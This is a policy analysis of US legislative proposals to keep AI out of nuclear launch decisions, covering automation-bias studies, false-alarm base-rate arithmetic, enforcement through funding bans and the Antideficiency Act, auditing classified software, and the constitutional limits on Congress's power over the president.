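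For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets 12 short films each and asked them to decide whether to shoot the person in each one. Some films had labels imitating object-recognition AI, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels had no detectable effect, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes. A president deciding whether to retaliate could not do the same, because nobody in the White House can see the missile and the sensor data would already have gone through software.

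*AI Nuclear Integration* describes an experiment much closer to a launch decision. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to judge each of five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea and decide whether to strike first. All of them saw 25 warning indicators, and some also saw a risk assessment that an AI had supposedly made from the same indicators. In the last crisis, the indicators did not look especially alarming, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a strike. The assessment used no extra information, so comparing participants who saw it with those who did not measures how far people deferred to it. The paper presents the results as evidence of automation bias.

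Nobody has run such an experiment on a president during a real attack. High stakes made the Israeli participants more skeptical of AI and might do the same to a president. But a president would have very little time and no direct way to check the warning, and both should increase reliance on AI.

### The case for AI in warning and advice

Supporters of using AI in nuclear command think it could prevent more mistakes than it causes. Chris McGuire, a former US official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI "has to be throughout" the nuclear command system and will be "hugely beneficial" for early warning, but he would leave the launch decision with the president. He also says people misquote the National Security Commission on AI, which wanted to restrict AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons, not keep it out of the whole system.

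In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, the space consultant Sarah Mineiro argued that the United States should rely more on AI to improve decisions in nuclear command, and Scharre argued against this. But Scharre also sees some benefits. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites him and Depp, along with Cox, Williams and Futter, for the view that AI could make attack warnings more accurate. Fewer false alarms would reduce the risk of an accidental war, and missing fewer real attacks would make a surprise strike less likely to succeed and therefore less tempting.

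Agahi describes several ways AI could shape a human's launch decision. In 2024, the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Another program could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches. AI could also look for strange patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a fault. Such a program might catch a problem like the faulty chip that caused the 1980 false alarms.

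AI could also give leaders more time, as Hays has suggested. If software shortened the assessment of an attack by two minutes, a president with eight minutes to decide would have ten.

### How often would an alert be real?

A better detector helps less than its accuracy suggests, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Nobody knows the true numbers, but suppose warning software assesses 1,000 suspicious events a year, such as test launches, fires and sensor glitches. Suppose one in 100,000 of these events is a real attack (the base rate), or one attack a century. Suppose also that the software catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alert for one in 1,000 harmless events.

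Over a century, the software would assess 100,000 events. It would very probably detect the one real attack, but it would also raise about 100 false alerts. Only about 1% of its alerts would be real, even though it classified 99.9% of events correctly. A president who heard that the system was "99.9% accurate" could easily mistake an alert for near-certain proof of an attack.

The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of real attacks detected and *f* for the false-alarm rate, is:

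Share of alerts that are real = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The second sensor in the third row also detects 99% of real attacks, and it confirms one in 100 false alerts.

| Illustrative situation | Events that are real attacks | Harmless events that cause an alert | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
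| Peacetime, with ten times fewer false alerts | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Peacetime, and an independent second sensor agrees | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 49% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Crisis, with unfamiliar data confusing the software | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |

In the second row, better software makes an alert about nine times more believable, which supporters of AI can cite. But most alerts would still be false, and adding an independent sensor would help more. An alert deserves more weight in a crisis because an attack is more likely, but most of that extra weight disappears if the crisis also makes the software err more often.

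Officers already know that false alarms happen, and they look at much more than a single alert. The calculation shows how much they must rely on the other evidence.

### Proposals that go further than a launch ban

The simplest way to restrict AI advice would be to keep machine learning out of missile warning and attack assessment. McGuire objects that this would also rule out software that might prevent false alarms. SIPRI says countries may keep adding AI anyway if they see a strategic advantage in it.

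A narrower limit could depend on whether people have time to check the AI's output. Presenters at the FAS workshop were less worried about output that people could check without time pressure than about uncheckable output meant for a rapid decision. Under this limit, AI could predict equipment failures, a use that Herbert Lin also favors in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), but its assessment of an attack could not reach the president until an officer had looked at the underlying sensor readings. Gillibrand's bill restricts the use of AI to choose nuclear targets but does not ban its use in warning systems. The drawback of the narrower limit is that it would restrict AI most during an attack, when its speed would be most useful.

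Congress could also require independent confirmation. The military already wants satellites and radar to agree, and a rule could require that data from at least one of them reach officers without going through AI. One faulty model then could not produce both warnings. The rule would also help meet the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's recommendation that decision-makers have tools for assessing an AI's conclusions.

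The confirmation has to be independent. If half of the false alerts in the example had a cause that also set off the second sensor, only about 2% of confirmed alerts would be real, down from 49%. The main objection to requiring confirmation is the time it takes. Radar might not detect an intercontinental missile until ten minutes after launch, and an enemy could destroy the radars first. A strict rule against launching without confirmation could stop a president from responding to a real attack before the missiles landed. A milder rule could require officers to report the two sources separately and tell the president if one was missing.

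Several groups want better testing. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends continuous testing, an officer responsible for AI in each unit, and records of software flaws and user mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists wants a risk assessment framework for nuclear command that covers automation bias, false output and software vulnerabilities. Williams proposes that every nuclear-armed country hold regular, independent "fail-safe" reviews to look for ways AI could contribute to an accidental or unauthorized launch.

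Testing works much better for common errors than for rare ones. To be 95% confident that software raises a false alert for fewer than one in 1,000 harmless events, testers would need it to handle about 3,000 in a row without a mistake, which would take three years at the example's rate of 1,000 a year. For fewer than one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 events, or 300 years. Simulations could supply the events faster but might leave out whatever made a real crisis unusual. Williams herself doubts that reviewers can still assume a technology can be adequately tested.

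Training and clearer explanations might help people judge AI advice. The West Point results suggest that education can reduce automation bias, and in the Israeli study, explanations made people consider AI recommendations more carefully. But Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Presidents do not take West Point's AI courses as part of the job, and they may have taken part in few launch exercises.

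The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for regular reports on AI in nuclear operations and independent audits. A military would resist publishing much of this, because a list of its software's weaknesses would help an enemy. The association also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. If a president did not expect to respond within minutes, officers would have time to check the AI's work and wait for other evidence. Opponents would say the United States could lose its land-based missiles while it waited. The Senate committee's defense bill would bar the Pentagon from lowering those missiles' alert level.

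## Could the prohibition be enforced, and could it bind a president?

Slotkin's nuclear clause sets no penalty and does not require the Pentagon to report or certify anything. The bill's reporting rules apply only to waivers for autonomous weapons, so Congress could end up knowing more about the software in drones than in missile control centers.

In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, raised the lack of penalties. He asked what the point of such bills would be if people who broke them got only a reprimand.

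A ban without its own penalty would still have some effect. Pentagon lawyers would treat it as binding, and the department could write it into regulations that service members can be court-martialed for breaking. But superiors enforce those regulations, and nobody is likely to install an AI launch system without their orders.

### Would a ban on funds be stronger?

The Markey–Lieu bill of 2023 restricted spending instead of conduct, so violations could have fallen under the Antideficiency Act. That law forbids federal officials to spend more than Congress has made available. If Congress bans spending on some purpose, the amount available for it is zero, so any spending on it breaks the law. Violators can be suspended or fired, and in some cases a court can fine them up to $5,000, imprison them for up to two years, or both. The agency must immediately report the violation to the president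 and Congress, with a copy to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. According to GAO's *Antideficiency Act Background*, the report should cover any discipline, new safeguards and referral to the Justice Department.

The executive branch and GAO disagree about which funding bans an agency can break without also violating the Antideficiency Act. In 2007, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Environmental Protection Agency would violate a permanent spending ban, but not the Antideficiency Act, if it bought light refreshments for outsiders at its conferences, because the ban was not in the act that supplied the agency's money. GAO's *Antideficiency Act--Applicability to Statutory Prohibitions on the Use of Appropriations* (2009) rejected that view, arguing that money is unavailable for a banned purpose whichever statute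 contains the ban.

Congress used to ban Pentagon propaganda every year in the defense spending act, then made the ban permanent in the NDAA for 2009. GAO pointed out that, on the Justice Department's reading, Congress would have weakened the ban by making it permanent, because the Pentagon would no longer have to report a violation.

The same disagreement would affect an AI ban.

| Form of the ban | Antideficiency Act, on GAO's reading | On the Justice Department's reading |
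|---|---|---|
| Ban on conduct, as in Slotkin's bill | Arguably applies | Does not apply |
| Ban on funds in an NDAA or separate law, as in the Markey–Lieu bill | Applies | Does not apply |
| Ban on funds in the yearly defense spending act, as in Lieu's September 2023 amendment | Applies | Applies |

The entry for Slotkin's bill is uncertain because her clause does not mention money. In a disability pension case that GAO cites, the Supreme Court said that an official who paid benefits despite a statutory bar would risk prosecution under the Antideficiency Act. By the same logic, the Pentagon would have no money for an unlawful launch system. The Justice Department's reading would probably matter more than GAO's, since executive agencies normally follow the department's legal opinions and its prosecutors decide whom to charge.

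A funding ban would be most useful if it covered developing, buying and installing an AI launch system as well as using one. The official who signed the contract would then risk a penalty years before any crisis. But such a ban could also stop the Pentagon from building a test system to study how an enemy's system might fail.

### What happened when the Pentagon broke a funding ban

On 31 May 2014, the Pentagon sent five Guantanamo detainees to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier held by the Taliban. Congress had barred the Pentagon from spending money on such transfers without 30 days' notice to certain committees. The defense secretary's written notice was dated the day of the transfer.

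GAO's *Department of Defense--Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (2014) found that the Pentagon had spent at least $988,400 unlawfully and had violated the Antideficiency Act. The Pentagon replied that the transfer was lawful despite the late notice, and that applying the ban here would be unconstitutional because waiting would have interfered with the president's duty to protect American lives. GAO declined to rule on the constitutional argument. According to Motherboard, the Pentagon's press secretary told reporters that officials had consulted the Justice Department beforehand.

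This is a discouraging precedent for a nuclear ban. Even the Justice Department's narrow reading of the Antideficiency Act would not have excluded the case, because the Pentagon's money came from the spending act that contained the restriction. GAO still took almost three months to issue its finding, and by then the detainees were already in Qatar. Agencies can take much longer to report their own violations. The Labor Department spent $498,095 without required notice in September 2017 and reported it in October 2024, according to GAO's *Antideficiency Act Reports* for fiscal year 2025.

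### Who would look for violations?

Under either kind of ban, the armed services committees could ask about launch software at closed hearings, demand documents and withhold money from programs whose managers gave poor answers. But they depend on the Pentagon for most of what they know about classified systems. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Responsible Statecraft that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress."

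The Pentagon's inspector general has auditors and investigators inside the department, but federal law lets the secretary of defense stop an audit that involves sensitive operational plans, such as those for nuclear war. The inspector general would have to tell Congress if the secretary did this, so the committees would at least know that an audit had been stopped.

GAO already reviews the cost and schedule of nuclear command programs, and Congress could ask it to check those programs for AI at the same time. A funding ban would give GAO's lawyers a clear role, since they regularly decide whether agencies have misspent money. Under a conduct ban, GAO could still investigate, but no agency would have a clear duty to send it a report.

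### Finding AI inside a classified system

Inspectors can't tell by looking at a radio or a launch console whether it uses machine learning, so checking for it is harder than counting missiles. A trained model is essentially a file of numbers and a program that does arithmetic with them. A subcontractor could include one in a component that the Pentagon bought for another reason, or replace a rule-based program with a trained one in a routine update, and the operator's screen might look the same afterward.

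Many components of the nuclear command system contain software from several companies. An inspector would have to decide whether each program was AI and whether its function was part of executing a launch, and Slotkin's bill leaves both questions partly open. Few outsiders could check the inspector's answers, because officials classify many details of the system and the people who understand a component best usually work for the company that built it or the office that bought it.

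An audit could start with contractors listing every piece of software they supplied, including code from other companies, and declaring which parts were trained on data. Auditors would then trace a simulated order from the president's authentication to the signal that fires a missile, marking every program that could create, change, delay or block the order. They would need access to source code for at least a sample of these programs, because a contractor might not know what its suppliers had used.

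Auditors could also test whether a launch still required people by running a simulated launch in which the crews did nothing and checking that no missile received a firing signal. This test would detect an automatic relay that contained no AI, but it would miss AI that entered the commands for two officers to approve. Slotkin's clause forbids that use of AI, so enforcing the clause would also require the inventory.

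An audit becomes outdated when the software changes. Slotkin's rules for autonomous weapons partly address this by requiring the secretary to notify Congress again if a system's algorithms come to differ substantially from those covered by the waiver. Congress could apply that rule to launch software and require a yearly certification that no AI carries out any step of a launch, with the details in a classified annex. The military already certifies equipment for nuclear use, so it could add this check to an existing review.

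A certification's reliability depends on who makes it. Xiaodon Liang told Responsible Statecraft that Congress was right to make the Pentagon justify new AI tools in nuclear work, as Gillibrand's bill would. González objected that the bill would let an under secretary such as Emil Michael, a strong supporter of military AI, approve those tools. An independent testing office would be a better choice, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its main one by two-thirds.

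The Senate committee's defense bill would give that office more work and create a database of AI failures and near misses, which auditors could search for problems that had appeared in similar software elsewhere. But the bill limits its requirements to autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, so it might not cover a computer that only passed on launch orders. Congress would also need to put any audit standard in the statute, because a standard that depended on Directive 3000.09 could change with the directive. President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite it in June 2026.

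### Could anyone sue?

Federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Courts usually reject injuries that the whole public shares, such as fear of nuclear war.

*Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (Rudesill, 2021) lists several cases that suggest a lawsuit would be difficult. In 1974, the Supreme Court held that a taxpayer lacked standing to challenge a statute on intelligence. In 2013, it rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had secretly monitored them. Someone suing over AI in a launch system would also struggle to prove it was there, because the evidence would be classified.

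Members of Congress have not had much more success in court. In 2000, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by members who argued that President Clinton had violated the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending forces into hostilities. Service members have also sued over their deployments. *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (Mulligan 2017), a Congressional Research Service memorandum, describes two such suits that judges dismissed. A missile officer whom the Air Force replaced with software would have a more personal injury, but a judge could still decide that the elected branches should resolve the dispute.

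A company that lost a launch-software contract to a rival selling AI might have a better chance of challenging the use of AI in court, since losing bidders can often challenge government contracts. It would have lost money and might know what its rival was selling. But the contract itself might be lawful, because Slotkin's clause bans using AI for a launch and doesn't ban buying it.

Congress could write a right to sue into the statute, but the Constitution would still require plaintiffs to show an injury. If a plaintiff won, a court could order the Pentagon to remove the software. That would have to happen before a crisis, because no court could hear a case in the minutes between a president's order and a launch.

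### The case for Congress's power

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, maintain a navy, declare war and "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces." Congress also controls federal spending. Supporters of limits on nuclear weapons argue that if Congress can refuse to create a force, it can take the smaller step of creating one with conditions on its use.

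The Supreme Court has often held presidents to such conditions in wartime. In 1804, it ruled that seizing certain American ships suspected of trading with France went beyond what Congress had allowed, although the president might have had the power to order the seizures if Congress had passed no law. During the Korean War, the Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills. In 2006, it held that President George W. Bush's military tribunals had to follow the statute on military justice. Mulligan found no case in which a court had struck down an act of Congress for intruding on the president's power to conduct military operations.

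Lawyers usually analyze such conflicts with a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in the steel case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress has forbidden it. A president who used AI in defiance of a ban would fall into the last category, and would have to show that the Constitution gives the president exclusive control of the matter.

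Rudesill argues that Congress has more room to legislate on nuclear weapons now than it had during the Cold War, partly because a future decision to use them is less likely to be a response to a sudden, massive attack. He also points to laws that limit how presidents may use force or treat enemies, including the ban on torture. That ban is a helpful comparison because it rules out a method even if a president believes the method would save lives.

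### The case for the president's power

Article II makes the president commander in chief. In an 1866 opinion, Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that Congress could not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns." The Supreme Court quoted a similar passage from the same opinion with approval in its 2006 decision on tribunals, although neither case depended on the point.

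The legal scholar Robert Turner, whom Mulligan quotes, compared a limit on using a particular weapon to a law ordering the president to move a unit from one hill to another. The Justice Department went further in a memorandum after the attacks of September 11, 2001, concluding that the president alone could decide the method, timing and nature of a military response to terrorism. Many scholars reject that view, but a future administration could cite it.

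The president's claim is strongest when the country is under attack. The Supreme Court upheld President Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, reasoning that a president must resist force without waiting for Congress. However, Congress had not forbidden the blockade, so the case does not establish that a president can ignore a statute during an attack.

The Senate debated these arguments in 1972, when William Fulbright proposed an amendment requiring Congress's approval for most first uses of nuclear weapons. Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, had no doubt that Congress could keep a weapon out of the arsenal, but he was unsure whether it could tell the president how to use one already in it. The Senate rejected the amendment by 68 votes to 10. Rudesill warns against treating the vote as a judgment on the constitutional question, since several senators objected for other reasons, such as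 the effect on Cold War deterrence.

### A ban on a tool or a limit on a choice?

Fulbright's amendment would have stopped a president from choosing a nuclear strike in many situations. Under Slotkin's clause, a president could still order any strike, as long as the military didn't use AI to launch it. Her ban is therefore easier to defend than Fulbright's as a rule about how the armed forces are equipped and run.

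Javits's distinction also helps her if the Pentagon has not yet built an AI launch system, because Congress would then be refusing to add a tool to the arsenal. The Congressional Research Service's *Can Congress Limit the President's Power to Launch Nuclear Weapons?* (2017) says Congress could probably end the production of nuclear weapons by cutting off funding, and keeping one kind of software out of them is a much smaller step.

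But Slotkin's clause bans only the use of AI, so the Pentagon could arguably build an AI launch system and keep it in reserve. If an attack then killed the missile crews and left the AI as the only way to fire, enforcing the ban would prevent the president from retaliating with those missiles. The president's lawyers could argue that Congress had taken away the power to defend the country. A ban on building or installing the system would avoid this situation and give Congress a stronger constitutional position.

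The Senate committee's ban raises a different problem because it concerns the decision to launch. In peacetime, a president could approve a rule that a computer will launch if it detects certain events, and then claim to have made the decision personally. Presidents have delegated nuclear authority before. Rudesill cites a Cold War estimate that, because of delegation and automation, almost half of US strategic weapons could have been fired without a presidential decision. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy was reportedly so worried about an unauthorized launch of American missiles in Turkey that he had their fuses removed.

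A president could argue that choosing when to delegate is part of command. Congress could answer that it has always made rules about who may hold military authority, and that a computer is not an officer. The ban also would not make the president consult anyone or let anyone veto an order, so it is less intrusive than a law requiring the president to consult the defense secretary before a strike. Mulligan says such a law could be seen as undermining the president's place at the top of the military.

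The constitutional objection would be much stronger if Congress banned AI from advising the president, because a president could reasonably claim some freedom to choose sources of information during an attack. Schiff's bill reduces this problem by allowing AI advice as long as a person remains involved.

### If a president refused to comply

According to Rudesill, most constitutional scholars believe that Congress and the president share power over war and that a statute normally prevails when the two disagree. Administrations have often taken a broader view of presidential power, and their lawyers would be the first to interpret an AI ban.

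A president who disliked the ban could sign the defense bill and attach a statement reserving the right to ignore the ban. President Obama did this in December 2013 with the notice requirement for Guantanamo transfers, which he said would be unconstitutional "in certain circumstances." The Bergdahl exchange followed five months later. Courts might never settle a similar dispute over AI, and Mulligan notes that many scholars expect Congress and the president to resolve such conflicts by negotiation, if at all.

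The ban would have more influence on the people under the president. Building an AI launch system would take years and involve engineers, lawyers, budget officials and officers, any of whom could object that its intended use was illegal. Rudesill makes a similar argument for his own proposal, a statute requiring a fuller decision process when there is time for one. He admits that the statute might not stop a determined president but says it would give officials new grounds to resist. An officer who received a launch order during an attack would have much less opportunity to object.

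### The objection from critics of sole authority

Some people who want to limit nuclear launches would dislike a ban that came with praise for the president's sole authority. Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* calls one-person control dangerous and contrary to what the Constitution's framers intended. Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022) criticizes Congress for failing to regulate the launch decision even after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. On this view, keeping the decision away from machines would not stop a president from ordering an unjustified strike.

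These critics also dispute where the president's power comes from. The Congressional Research Service describes sole authority in a primer as inherent in the role of commander in chief. Brookings held a session for congressional staff in 2020 on whether this common assumption was correct. Rudesill thinks it is wrong to treat nuclear weapons as belonging to the president alone, and blames decades of inaction by Congress for making the arrangement seem permanent.

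Slotkin's office endorsed sole authority when it described her bill, but the bill's text does not, and critics of sole authority have good reason to keep it that way. If Congress endorsed sole authority in a statute, a president could claim to be acting with its approval, which is the strongest position in Jackson's framework. That could make it harder to argue for a later limit on first use, such as the one Markey and Lieu proposed in 2017. Congress can avoid this problem by requiring a human decision without specifying whose.

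### What the limit to the Defense Department leaves open

Slotkin's clause binds only the Department of Defense, but a president who told the department to use AI for a launch would be ordering it to break the law. The clause would probably also cover software run by the military aides and communications staff who travel with the president, because they are mostly service members.

The Senate committee's ban applies to the secretary of defense, who has little part in a launch. According to Brookings (2020), the secretary or another official generally verifies that the order came from the president. A lawyer could argue that the ban wouldn't apply if the president used an AI decision system and dealt directly with military commanders, without involving the secretary. This argument is weak because the secretary's department would still have had to buy and run the system, but Congress could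 rule it out by naming the whole department in the ban.

The bans' coverage of civilian agencies is a more realistic gap. The CIA is outside the Defense Department, and neither ban would stop it from giving the president an AI model's recommendation to launch. The Atomic Energy Act also lets the president direct the civilian side of the nuclear program to deliver weapons to the military "for such use as he deems necessary" for national defense. Mulligan notes that some lawyers could read this as Congress approving broad presidential control. A later ban on AI would override that permission where the two conflicted, but only for the officials it covered.

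Allies are outside both bans as well. Under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, pilots from several European countries would drop American bombs in a war. American personnel guard those bombs and would have to release them on the president's order, and the bans would apply to that step. But they would not stop an ally from using AI aboard its own aircraft to decide when to drop the bomb.
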